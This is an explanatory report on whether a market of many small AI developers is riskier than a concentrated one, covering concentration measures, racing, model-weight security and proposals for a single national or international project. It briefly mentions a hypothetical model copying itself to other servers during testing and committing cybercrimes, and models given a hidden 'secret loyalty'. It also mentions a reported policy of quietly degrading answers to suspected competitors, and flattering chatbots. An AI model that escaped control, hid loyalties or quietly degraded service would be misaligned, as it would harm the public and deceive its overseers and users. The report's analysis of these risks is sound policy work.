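# Does a market of many small AI developers carry more or less risk than a concentrated one?

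## What is being compared, and what counts as risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that learn their abilities from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In this report, a developer is an organisation that trains or substantially modifies such models, not one that only uses them. The best-known developers in 2026 are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta and SpaceXAI (Grok), and there are dozens of smaller ones.

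People who study AI safety disagree about whether a few large developers or many small ones would be less dangerous. Those who favour a few argue that large developers race each other less, have more to lose and are easier to oversee. Those who favour many argue that relying on a few large developers creates single points of failure and lets their mistakes go uncorrected. Others argue that the number of firms matters much less than the rules that bind all of them.

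### Number, size and rivalry

The question treats the number of developers, their size and how hard they compete as one thing, but each can change independently. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, reports that the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The brief still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" (dominated by a few sellers). Yet quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period, and a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months.

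Korinek and Vipra (2024) described much the same thing two years earlier in *Concentrating Intelligence*. The top models were so alike that users comparing answers would have preferred OpenAI's best to Google's only about 52% of the time, and prices barely covered running costs. They likened this to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which even two sellers of the same good undercut each other until the price equals the cost. So a market with few developers can be fiercely competitive, and one with hundreds could have little competition if they worked in separate niches.

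"Small" can describe three kinds of AI developer. A small frontier developer makes some of the most capable models in existence and is small only compared with its rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI, probably the fifth-largest user of computing power among frontier developers, had the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A small open-weight developer publishes its model's trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can download, alter and run the model, and it cannot recall them afterwards. Other small firms adapt somebody else's model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialised data such as a hospital's treatment records. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, so this third group can grow very large.

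These kinds of developers pose different dangers. A frontier developer may create a model with a harmful ability that no earlier model had. Once a developer releases a model's weights, no one can control how its abilities are used. A firm that fine-tunes a model may damage a safeguard without noticing, or deploy the model in a setting the original developer never tested.

*Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes concentration of development from concentration of service and of control. A few developers could license their models to hundreds of hosting companies, and millions of users could still decide what the models do. The safety dispute is mostly about development, but the worry about single points of failure also applies to hosting.

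### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's activity. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with only one firm has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market with a great many tiny firms has an HHI near 0.

The marketing agency Momentic reports in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT received 56.6% of the web visits to seven chatbots in October 2026, ahead of Gemini with 24.7% and Claude with 11.7%. The other four were much smaller, with 3.5% for DeepSeek, 1.9% for Grok, 0.8% for Perplexity and 0.7% for Microsoft Copilot. The sum of the squares of these shares gives an HHI of about 3,970. A market of about 2.5 equal-sized firms would have the same HHI (10,000 divided by 3,970). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial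 Intelligence*, notes that American antitrust agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500.

Because the HHI squares market shares, small developers barely affect it. A hundred new developers with 0.1% of the market each would add a single point to the index from their own shares. A market of four equal firms scores 2,500, and a market in which one firm has half the sales and a thousand tiny firms split the rest equally scores nearly the same. Anyone worried about the thousand tiny firms will therefore learn nothing about them from the HHI. Akimitsu also reports a warning from competition economists that a high index does not prove market power, since an efficient firm may simply have won customers. The index is even weaker evidence of how careful firms are.

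### Why AI development tends to concentrate

Costs are a large part of the reason AI development tends to concentrate in a few firms. A developer pays for training before it has any customers, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Serving one more customer costs little by comparison, so a developer with ten times the customers spreads the training bill over ten times the sales (economies of scale). The same model can also edit prose, check code and plan holidays, which spreads the bill over many lines of business (economies of scope).

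Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used for leading models had increased about fourfold a year and spending on it about threefold, so that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market has grown too. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Costs and revenue seem to be growing at similar rates, so it is unclear how many frontier developers the market can support.

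Feedback from users also favors concentration, though perhaps less strongly than people assume. Conversations with users supply training data, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard this as the main source of improvement, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit if extra data loses its value quickly enough. Habit also keeps customers from switching. The most important feedback loop could be that a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, which may widen its lead. Korinek and Vipra fear that the market could "tip" as digital platforms did, with only one or a few firms surviving after years of loss-making competition. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with two other start-ups.

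Companies have kept entering the market despite these forces. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had a better one. xAI, the forerunner of SpaceXAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Hardly any of these forces affect firms that only fine-tune models. The forces probably lead to a market with few developers at the frontier and many small ones around it, so anyone who wants many small frontier developers would have to work against the economics.

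### How concentrated each layer was in 2026

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for successive layers of the AI supply chain, using the latest figures available in July 2026. The table shows his results alongside indices calculated from other published market shares.

| Layer | What the shares measure | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | Supply; ASML is the only maker | about 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |
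| Advanced chip packaging | Supply, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | Supply, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
| Chip design software | Supply, 2025 | 2,030 | 4.9 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud computing | Cloud infrastructure services, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
| Models | Computing used by five frontier developers, December 2025 | about 2,200 | 4.5 | Epoch AI |
| Models | Usage on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
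| Models | Number of frontier models released, 2025 | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
| Chatbots | Web visits, October 2026 | about 3,970 | 2.5 | Momentic |

The hardware figures are more robust. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for AI chips, only the leading firm's share, which is 86%. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about 70% and forecasts that it will shrink as cloud companies design their own chips. Even a 70% share would add 4,900 points to the index.

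The cloud index covers all kinds of cloud services, including those that run web shops and payrolls. Ownership of AI chips is a narrower measure. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership doesn't show which developers use the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

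How concentrated the model layer appears depends almost entirely on the measure. The index of 490 counts releases, so a model that hardly anyone runs counts as much as one with a billion users. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many competing models but doesn't capture people who use ChatGPT directly. Akimitsu's conclusion that concentration among models is modest relies heavily on that one platform.

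Chatbot traffic gives a very different and unstable picture. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of web visits falling from about 76% to 53% in the year to May 2026. But EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate, including mobile apps, that ChatGPT had over 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September, putting the HHI above 6,500.

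Ranking the developers by revenue reverses the order. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), compared with $50 billion for OpenAI that month (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Surveys of business customers also rank the two companies differently. The investor Menlo Ventures (2025) found Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 32% to 25% in usage, while another investor, a16z, found that OpenAI received about 56% of spending.

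Computing power is probably the best guide to who could create a new danger, and chatbot sessions are probably the best guide to how many people one company's failure would affect. The computing index is rough because it leaves out every developer beyond the top five, which raises it, and because estimates for Google DeepMind range from about 1.0 to 2.5 million chips. The developers' nationality also matters, since regulators usually have little power outside their own country. Akimitsu's index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026 (on a partial year), because nearly all frontier models now come from the United States and China.

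### What counts as risk

Risk here means the chance and size of harm to people outside the developer, whether from an accident, misuse of a model, or a model that nobody can control. Researchers seldom observe this risk directly, so they use proxies.

An accident rate is the number of accidents per unit of activity, such as deaths per 100,000 workers. The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose a developer with a billion users has two serious incidents in a year and a developer with a million users has one. The larger developer has twice as many incidents, but the smaller one has 500 times as many per user. Workplace statistics raise a similar problem because many of them describe establishments, which are single physical workplaces. A firm may own many establishments, so a small one can belong to a very large company.

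A compliance rate is the share of regulated firms or sites that meet the rules when inspected, so it is only as good a measure of safety as the rules themselves. Oversight cost is what a regulator or auditor must spend to reach a given confidence that firms are safe. It tends to rise with the number of firms when each inspection has a fixed cost. A correlated failure is one in which several firms or systems fail together from a shared cause.

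### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose n developers of equal size each have the same chance p of a serious failure in a given year, and that one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. A single developer gets through the year without a serious failure with probability 1 − p, and all n do with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The values of p below are illustrations, not estimates.

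| Developers | Chance that each fails | Chance that at least one fails | Average share of the market that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 30 | 2% | 45.5% | 2% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 0.2% |

Going from three developers to thirty, each with the same 2% chance of failure, raises the chance of at least one failure from 6% to 45%. To bring it back to 6%, each of the thirty would have to be ten times less likely to fail. But if the harm from a failure is proportional to the developer's size, thirty small developers do no more damage on average than three large ones, as the last column shows, because their failures are more frequent but smaller. The 45% matters most when a single failure anywhere would be enough to cause a disaster, such as the release of a model that helps people make a pathogen.

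Now suppose the failures are fully correlated, for example because every developer relies on the same flawed component. If each developer has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of any failure is 2% whether there are three developers or thirty, but when one fails, they all do. The average share that fails is still 2%. Intermediate cases are more realistic. Suppose thirty firms fine-tune three base models, ten firms to each, and each base model and each firm separately has a 2% chance of going wrong. There are then 33 independent ways to fail, and the chance of at least one is about 49%. A flaw in a base model would affect ten firms at once.

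The comparison also depends on whether having more developers means more training runs in total. Suppose there are thirty runs a year, each with a 0.2% chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 5.8% whether three developers do ten runs each or thirty developers do one each, even though the risk per developer falls from about 2% to 0.2%. Splitting the work raises the total risk only if small developers are more dangerous per run, or if they repeat each other's work and so increase the number of runs.

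### Where the answer turns

The comparison depends first on whether a small developer takes more or less care than a large one for the same amount of work. A developer's ability to pay for harm affects how much care it takes. A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to prevent losses beyond the value of those assets. Ease of oversight also affects care, since a regulator with a fixed budget can examine each developer more closely when there are three than when there are thirty.

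The formula also assumes that p stays the same as n changes, and racing would break that assumption. Racing means developing faster and less carefully than firms would if they decided together, because each fears being overtaken. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety research, and economists have modelled whether extra competitors make this worse. A common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every developer, could lower p whatever the value of n. But many laws exempt smaller developers from stricter duties, through either a size threshold (set by revenue, staff or assets) or a compute threshold (set by the number of operations used to train a model).

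The main remaining question is how correlated the developers are, and counting them is a poor way to judge that. Thirty companies that rent computing from the same few cloud providers, run on chips that one firm packages, and fine-tune the same open-weight model are much less independent than you would expect from their number.

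## The case for a few large developers

People who favour a few large developers argue that they would race less, have more to lose, be easier to oversee, and be able to spread the cost of safety staff, testing and security over more sales. The case is strongest if all four claims are true. A developer that isn't rushing has time to test its models, and one with a large income can afford to. Fear of losing that income gives it a reason to act on the results, and a regulator who knows the firm can tell whether it did. But any of the claims could be false even if the others are true. For example, large developers might have plenty of money for safety but spend it on chips instead.

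### Less pressure to hurry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives the most direct economic argument for reducing the number of developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a market with more firms puts more of its resources into speed.

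In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda describes policies that "limit the number of competitors and then offer support", so that the remaining firms have room for both safety and new capabilities. In the model, extra resources can make a market with few firms safer, but they make a market with too many firms more dangerous. A government that subsidised computing power for every AI start-up might therefore increase the risk.

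The three economists claim only that consolidation can help "in some environments". They also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, because private competitors might respond by slowing down. Such a project would add a developer, so their argument depends on who the competitors are as well as how many there are. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that developers each race harder as their number grows, but favours a common rule rather than a reduction in the number of firms.

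### Spreading the cost of safety

Many safety costs depend on the model and hardly at all on the number of customers. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a basic programme of testing and security costs each developer $1 billion a year, and that all developers together earn $150 billion. Three equal developers would each spend 2% of their revenue on the programme, or $3 billion in total. Thirty would each spend 20%, or $30 billion in total, which would give each of them more reason to skimp.

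Other costs rise with use. A developer with more customers has more conversations to check for misuse, so its size saves it much less on this work.

### What it takes to protect one model

Security is probably the best example of a cost that a small developer can't scale down. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the original developer's safeguards. A state that wants the weights will try as hard to steal them from a small company as from a large one.

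A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. SL1 protects against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and SL5 against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack the weights in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer must also protect the research ideas behind its models, which is harder because the ideas are spread around an organisation. A later RAND report lists 44 ways to steal them.

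IFP, the Institute for Progress, has described what a national effort to reach SL5 would involve:

- **Software.** A leading developer may have billions of lines of code. Specialists would have to search it for weaknesses, rewrite vulnerable parts and, where possible, prove mathematically that critical parts behave as intended.
- **Hardware.** Chips and servers would need protection against tampering and against signals that leak information. Someone would have to trace components from the factory to the data centre, including the shipping routes.
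- **People.** Staff with access to weights would go through background checks. Even they would work through systems that limit how much data can leave, and the most sensitive work would happen on machines with no outside connection.
- **Buildings.** IFP says that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states. Full-scale facilities that could do both would need tens of billions of dollars.
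- **Practice attacks.** Every three months, government hackers would try to break in, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords.

Some of this security work takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier developers and government partners, concentrates on construction, hardware purchases and other work with long lead times. It says this work has to begin now if SL5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that security is simpler and cheaper when companies build it in from the start. This favours firms that can plan several years ahead.

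Protecting the weights of a finished model may be easier than the list suggests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could already build secure data centres with proven technology, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. These centres would only run finished models, so the developer would still have to protect the weights during training.

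If thirty developers have models of similar power, all thirty need this protection, because a thief can target the one with the weakest security. The total cost of security therefore rises with the number of developers, and so does the number of places where someone could make a mistake.

The cost wouldn't rise thirtyfold, though. A developer with a tenth of the chips needs a smaller building, and much of the "tens of billions" would pay for capacity, but code audits, staff vetting and practice attacks are closer to fixed costs. Small developers could also share secure facilities. IFP proposes that the government own these facilities and run them in partnership with companies, so several developers might rent space in one. That would reduce the cost but put many models behind the same defences, so one successful attack could reach all of them.

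The argument also doesn't apply to every small developer, only to those that keep powerful models closed. A developer that publishes its weights has no secret weights to protect, and a company that fine-tunes a public model has little that a foreign spy couldn't already download.

A developer that can afford strong security may still not buy it. *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were at around SL2 to SL3. SL2 keeps out professional criminals looking for an easy target, but not organised syndicates or insiders. IFP found that Google DeepMind, whose parent is one of the world's richest companies, planned only SL2 even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

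IFP gives two reasons why developers underinvest in security. A developer bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and a developer that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't falls behind them. Because of the second reason, the fixed-cost argument relies on the claim that fewer developers would be in less of a hurry. Three rich developers in a close race could all leave their weights poorly protected.

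### More to lose and easier to watch

If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, customers might leave and governments might shut the company down, putting its $81 billion of annualized revenue at risk. A start-up with no revenue has much less to lose. A large developer also has more to lose when the danger is common to all developers. In Gan's model, each developer counts only its own share of the harm, which is a third when there are three equal developers and a thirtieth when there are thirty. But neither share includes the public's losses, so a developer that fully accounts for its own ruin may still take risks that the public would not accept.

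In finance, some economists similarly argue that supervisors can monitor a few large banks more closely than thousands of small ones, and that a bank with little competition has more reason to avoid risks that could end its profits. Supervisors can station examiners permanently inside the largest banks but not at every small one. Critics reply that large banks are also harder to understand. Both points apply to AI. Having only five companies to watch does little to help a regulator that can't examine how they work.

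American officials have started to get some of that access. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to share early versions of their models before release. A single office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, leads the evaluations. Another IFP proposal estimates that a federal programme to monitor AI, evaluate models and set standards would cost up to $84 million. That is about a thousandth of Anthropic's annualized revenue, so finding enough skilled evaluators may be harder than finding the money.

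Agreements are also easier to reach when there are only a few large developers, because a president can quickly bring their executives together. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, keep an internal team that checks those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. But the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

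### A single project

Some people would go further and have only one frontier developer, though not all of them want this for the sake of caution. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" so that the United States would win the race to AGI.

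Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combines that aim with an argument about safety in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will lead the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) and that the leading developers will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). The government wouldn't necessarily own the merged project, and their relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

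Aschenbrenner presents a government project mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option. He doubts that any private company could withstand Chinese espionage without help from the intelligence services. He also argues that a country with a lead may need to use up some of it to solve safety problems, which competing companies can't do unless they coordinate. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI systems were improving each other from week to week. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

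Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies, whose members would agree to ban frontier training outside it. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. With a monopoly, it could slow down at dangerous moments, and even a pause of a few months might be very valuable. To stay well ahead of everyone else, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which the author accepts in exchange for the ability to stop.

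The note acknowledges drawbacks, including bureaucracy, abuse of power and the difficulty of keeping secrets among several governments. Forethought's assessment of a narrower idea, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, says that centralising would probably make model weights harder for China to steal but might also make China try harder.

Ackerman (2026) wants public control for a different reason, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a technology this dangerous shouldn't belong to oligarchs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2025), which has long warned about advanced AI, concludes that even with a single, tightly controlled international project and every competitor banned, by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, banning competitors only gives the remaining developer more time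 to learn how.

### Influence and secrecy

A company large enough to afford this security can also afford lobbyists. Officials may come to depend on it for information and services, and so hesitate to punish it. Close contact with a few firms helps a regulator understand them, but it also gives those firms more influence over the regulator.

Events in 2026 give this objection some support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House meeting: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results. Earlier in the year, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that developers outside the inner circle had complained. When a government and a few companies settle matters privately, outsiders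 can't tell whether the oversight is any good.

Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support industry-wide regulation because it relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. So large developers that lobby for rules aren't necessarily trying to shut out smaller ones. This is a fair point about motives, but it doesn't make private agreements any easier to inspect.

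Aschenbrenner replies that private control is the greater danger. He argues that a chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, while elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. Countries don't limit the state's power over nuclear weapons by giving many companies their own arsenals. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of a government AI project, to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Congress knew nothing about.

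Forethought relies less on existing institutions. In its plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and their leaders would all have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The author included these safeguards in case the United States tried to seize the project once it had AGI.

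Both replies defend a project under public control. They do little to support the case for fewer private developers, because a merger between two AI companies doesn't create Senate confirmations, foreign votes or shutdown switches. Under the 2026 accord, the nearest equivalents are an auditor that each company hires and a committee of its own board.

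## The case for many developers

People who favour many developers worry that the best-funded one may be wrong. If three companies rely on the same safety method and it has a hidden flaw, nobody has an alternative ready. Independent developers would try different methods, and each would have a commercial reason to expose the others' mistakes. Customers could leave a careless developer. If one company failed, the others would keep running, and a government could shut one down without severely damaging the economy. No small group would control a technology that might determine who holds power.

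### Catching mistakes

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most capable models only if a few private companies let them. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he thinks secrecy is the wrong response, because medicine and aviation became safer when people could openly challenge assumptions and find errors.

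Konwinski's main example is a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026, which could quietly worsen its product's answers to users who appeared to be training a competing model. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed it. He objects less to the decision than to the company's belief that it was entitled to make it. The episode only partly supports his case, because outsiders got a large developer to correct itself. But they could do so only because they knew about the policy.

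In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that safety research needs deep access to models. If just a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have that access.

Having thirty developers raises the chance that at least one of them finds a flaw, for the same reason that it raises the chance that at least one has a failure. Suppose each team that studies a model has a 30% chance of spotting a problem. Three independent teams would find it 66% of the time, and ten would find it 97% of the time. If all ten ran the same tests, though, they would be hardly more likely to find it than one team.

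More companies don't automatically mean more methods, either. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier developers still rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model towards answers that people rate highly) and methods derived from it. A fundamentally new approach would cost a lot up front and rivals could copy it, so competition can discourage the research needed to diversify methods.

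Publishing weights is one way to let more people look for flaws. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a letter that 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, signed in July. Scott (2026) reports that the number of signatories had passed 270 by early August. They argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, while many teams can find and fix the weaknesses of an open one. But nobody can recall released weights, as the signatories admit, so a team that repairs an open model can't make anyone else install the repair. Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to developers of every size.

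Konwinski supports openness, but not unconditionally. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give independent scientists frontier-scale computing power. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest developers' budgets. The commons would be one more large institution, so it might provide much of the benefit he wants without a market of many small firms.

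### Keeping failures apart

Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that American AI could become a "digital monoculture". He means a market in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses. As an example of relying on too few suppliers, he cites July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies. (CrowdStrike later signed the open-weights letter, which warns of "single points of failure".)

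Having more developers makes the system more resilient only if customers spread themselves among them. CrowdStrike had many competitors during its 2024 outage, but they didn't help airports that had already installed its software. Having more developers may also make the threat of punishment more credible, because a government will hesitate to close a company that hospitals depend on if they have few alternatives.

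### Prices and innovation

Much of the writing in favour of competition is about cheaper or newer products, which aren't necessarily safer. In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, an essay for the Civitas Institute, Frazier (2026) compares AI with the American telegraph under Western Union. In 1883, sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. That is a good argument against monopoly prices, but it isn't evidence about accidents. His complaint that Western Union neglected its network is more relevant to risk.

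Corrigan's best example is also about innovation. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, invented an answering machine and a speakerphone. The company kept both off the market because it feared they would hurt its existing business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents, and economists later found 15% more follow-on innovation outside telecommunications. Corrigan adds that competition helps innovation only up to a point, because firms with thin profits can't afford much research.

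Innovation matters for safety if some of the new ideas are safer. Corrigan reports that large firms tend to improve existing products, while small ones more often try something different. Those small firms could be very valuable if today's safety methods stop working on more capable models. Corrigan cites DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose efficient methods surprised American companies, as a warning about complacency. But small firms could also find cheaper ways to build dangerous models, and cheaper training lets more people train powerful models carelessly.

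### Do customers reward safety?

Frazier argues that if two labs offered equally capable models, customers would take safety into account. For this to happen, customers need to know how risky each model is and have a choice of models that differ in safety, ability and price. He thinks customers are becoming better informed, partly because California's SB 53 makes developers disclose safety information. He considers the choice far too narrow, with OpenAI holding about 60% of the consumer market.

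Customers may also find it hard to switch providers. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* says that providers of closed models lock in the software developers who build on them. It cites research showing that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper and increasingly comparable.

Even well-informed customers with plenty of choice care mostly about harm to themselves. Trout therefore separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt third parties, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. The table gives his examples for AI.

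| Who is hurt | Small and frequent | Rare and catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A user follows a model's bad advice | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major platform |
| Third parties | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work | A model copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers have the most influence over frequent accidents that hurt them. A developer that stopped its models from making things up would win a lot of business, so Trout expects developers to work on this anyway. But a customer gains little from a lower chance of a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people, and can't easily tell which developer has lowered that chance. Some of the economic models Trout reviews also find that reputation does less to keep products safe when there are more competitors.

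Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider selling to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. This harms the agency, so it will spend money on a safer model. Competition makes such businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. His model also has only one provider, so it shows that customers can put pressure on a monopolist, but it doesn't show that they need many developers to choose from.

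Grok is a real case in which most of the victims weren't customers. In January 2026 its users flooded the social network X with sexualised images of real people who had not consented. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that Grok's American market share rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. An analyst thought the main reason was promotion on X, which has the same owner. The scandal may have driven some users away, but not enough to cancel out the promotion. Frazier suggested the same month that Grok's risks might make companies slower to adopt it, which could still be true.

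Sometimes customers prefer a product that is bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

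Frazier answers that company boards and insurers will examine a model before they sign a contract, because an AI incident could be costly for them too. That should help when an incident would hurt the buyer, but not when a model escapes during testing, before it has any buyers.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund his research, would make developers insure themselves against catastrophes. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster, whoever the victims are, can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. He thinks the scheme would need a legal mandate and would work best with a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers. The scheme is a reasonable way to protect third parties, but it relies on law rather than customers to discipline developers, and it suits a concentrated market at least as well as a crowded one.

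Frazier concedes that having many frontier developers may make theft of weights or loss of control more likely. He accepts that risk because he thinks domination by a few firms guarantees stagnation.

### One Western project or several

The argument about power doesn't depend on customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not itself a catastrophe, so the argument also needs to explain how that power becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it. Forethought tries to explain this in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a rough research note from December 2024 that compares a single project with several.

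A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still compete, and regulation might slow separate companies anyway. Competition can also produce what Forethought calls "races to the top", in which developers scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible. Forethought's note gives no evidence of how often this happens.

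The effect of a merger on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down later. But China might respond by centralising its own efforts, or by blockading Taiwan to hold the Americans back. And if a government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

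A single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but attacks might be stronger and come earlier. Larger projects have more of some weak points, such as staff and buildings, so a very large one could have more of these than several smaller ones combined. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has far greater resources. If pooled computing power produces a dangerous model two years sooner, the project also has two years less to prepare its defences.

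Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power, for three reasons. First, rival developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. Without them, it would be easier to give a model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Second, a project with no rivals has little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else could fall far behind. Third, a president can work much more closely with one project than with five, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country.

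A single project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could abandon such a policy once they were powerful enough, whereas a developer with competitors couldn't just decide to stop having them. Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem. Its 2026 proposal for a coalition of democracies, with divided votes and shared shutdown switches, is partly an attempt to solve it.

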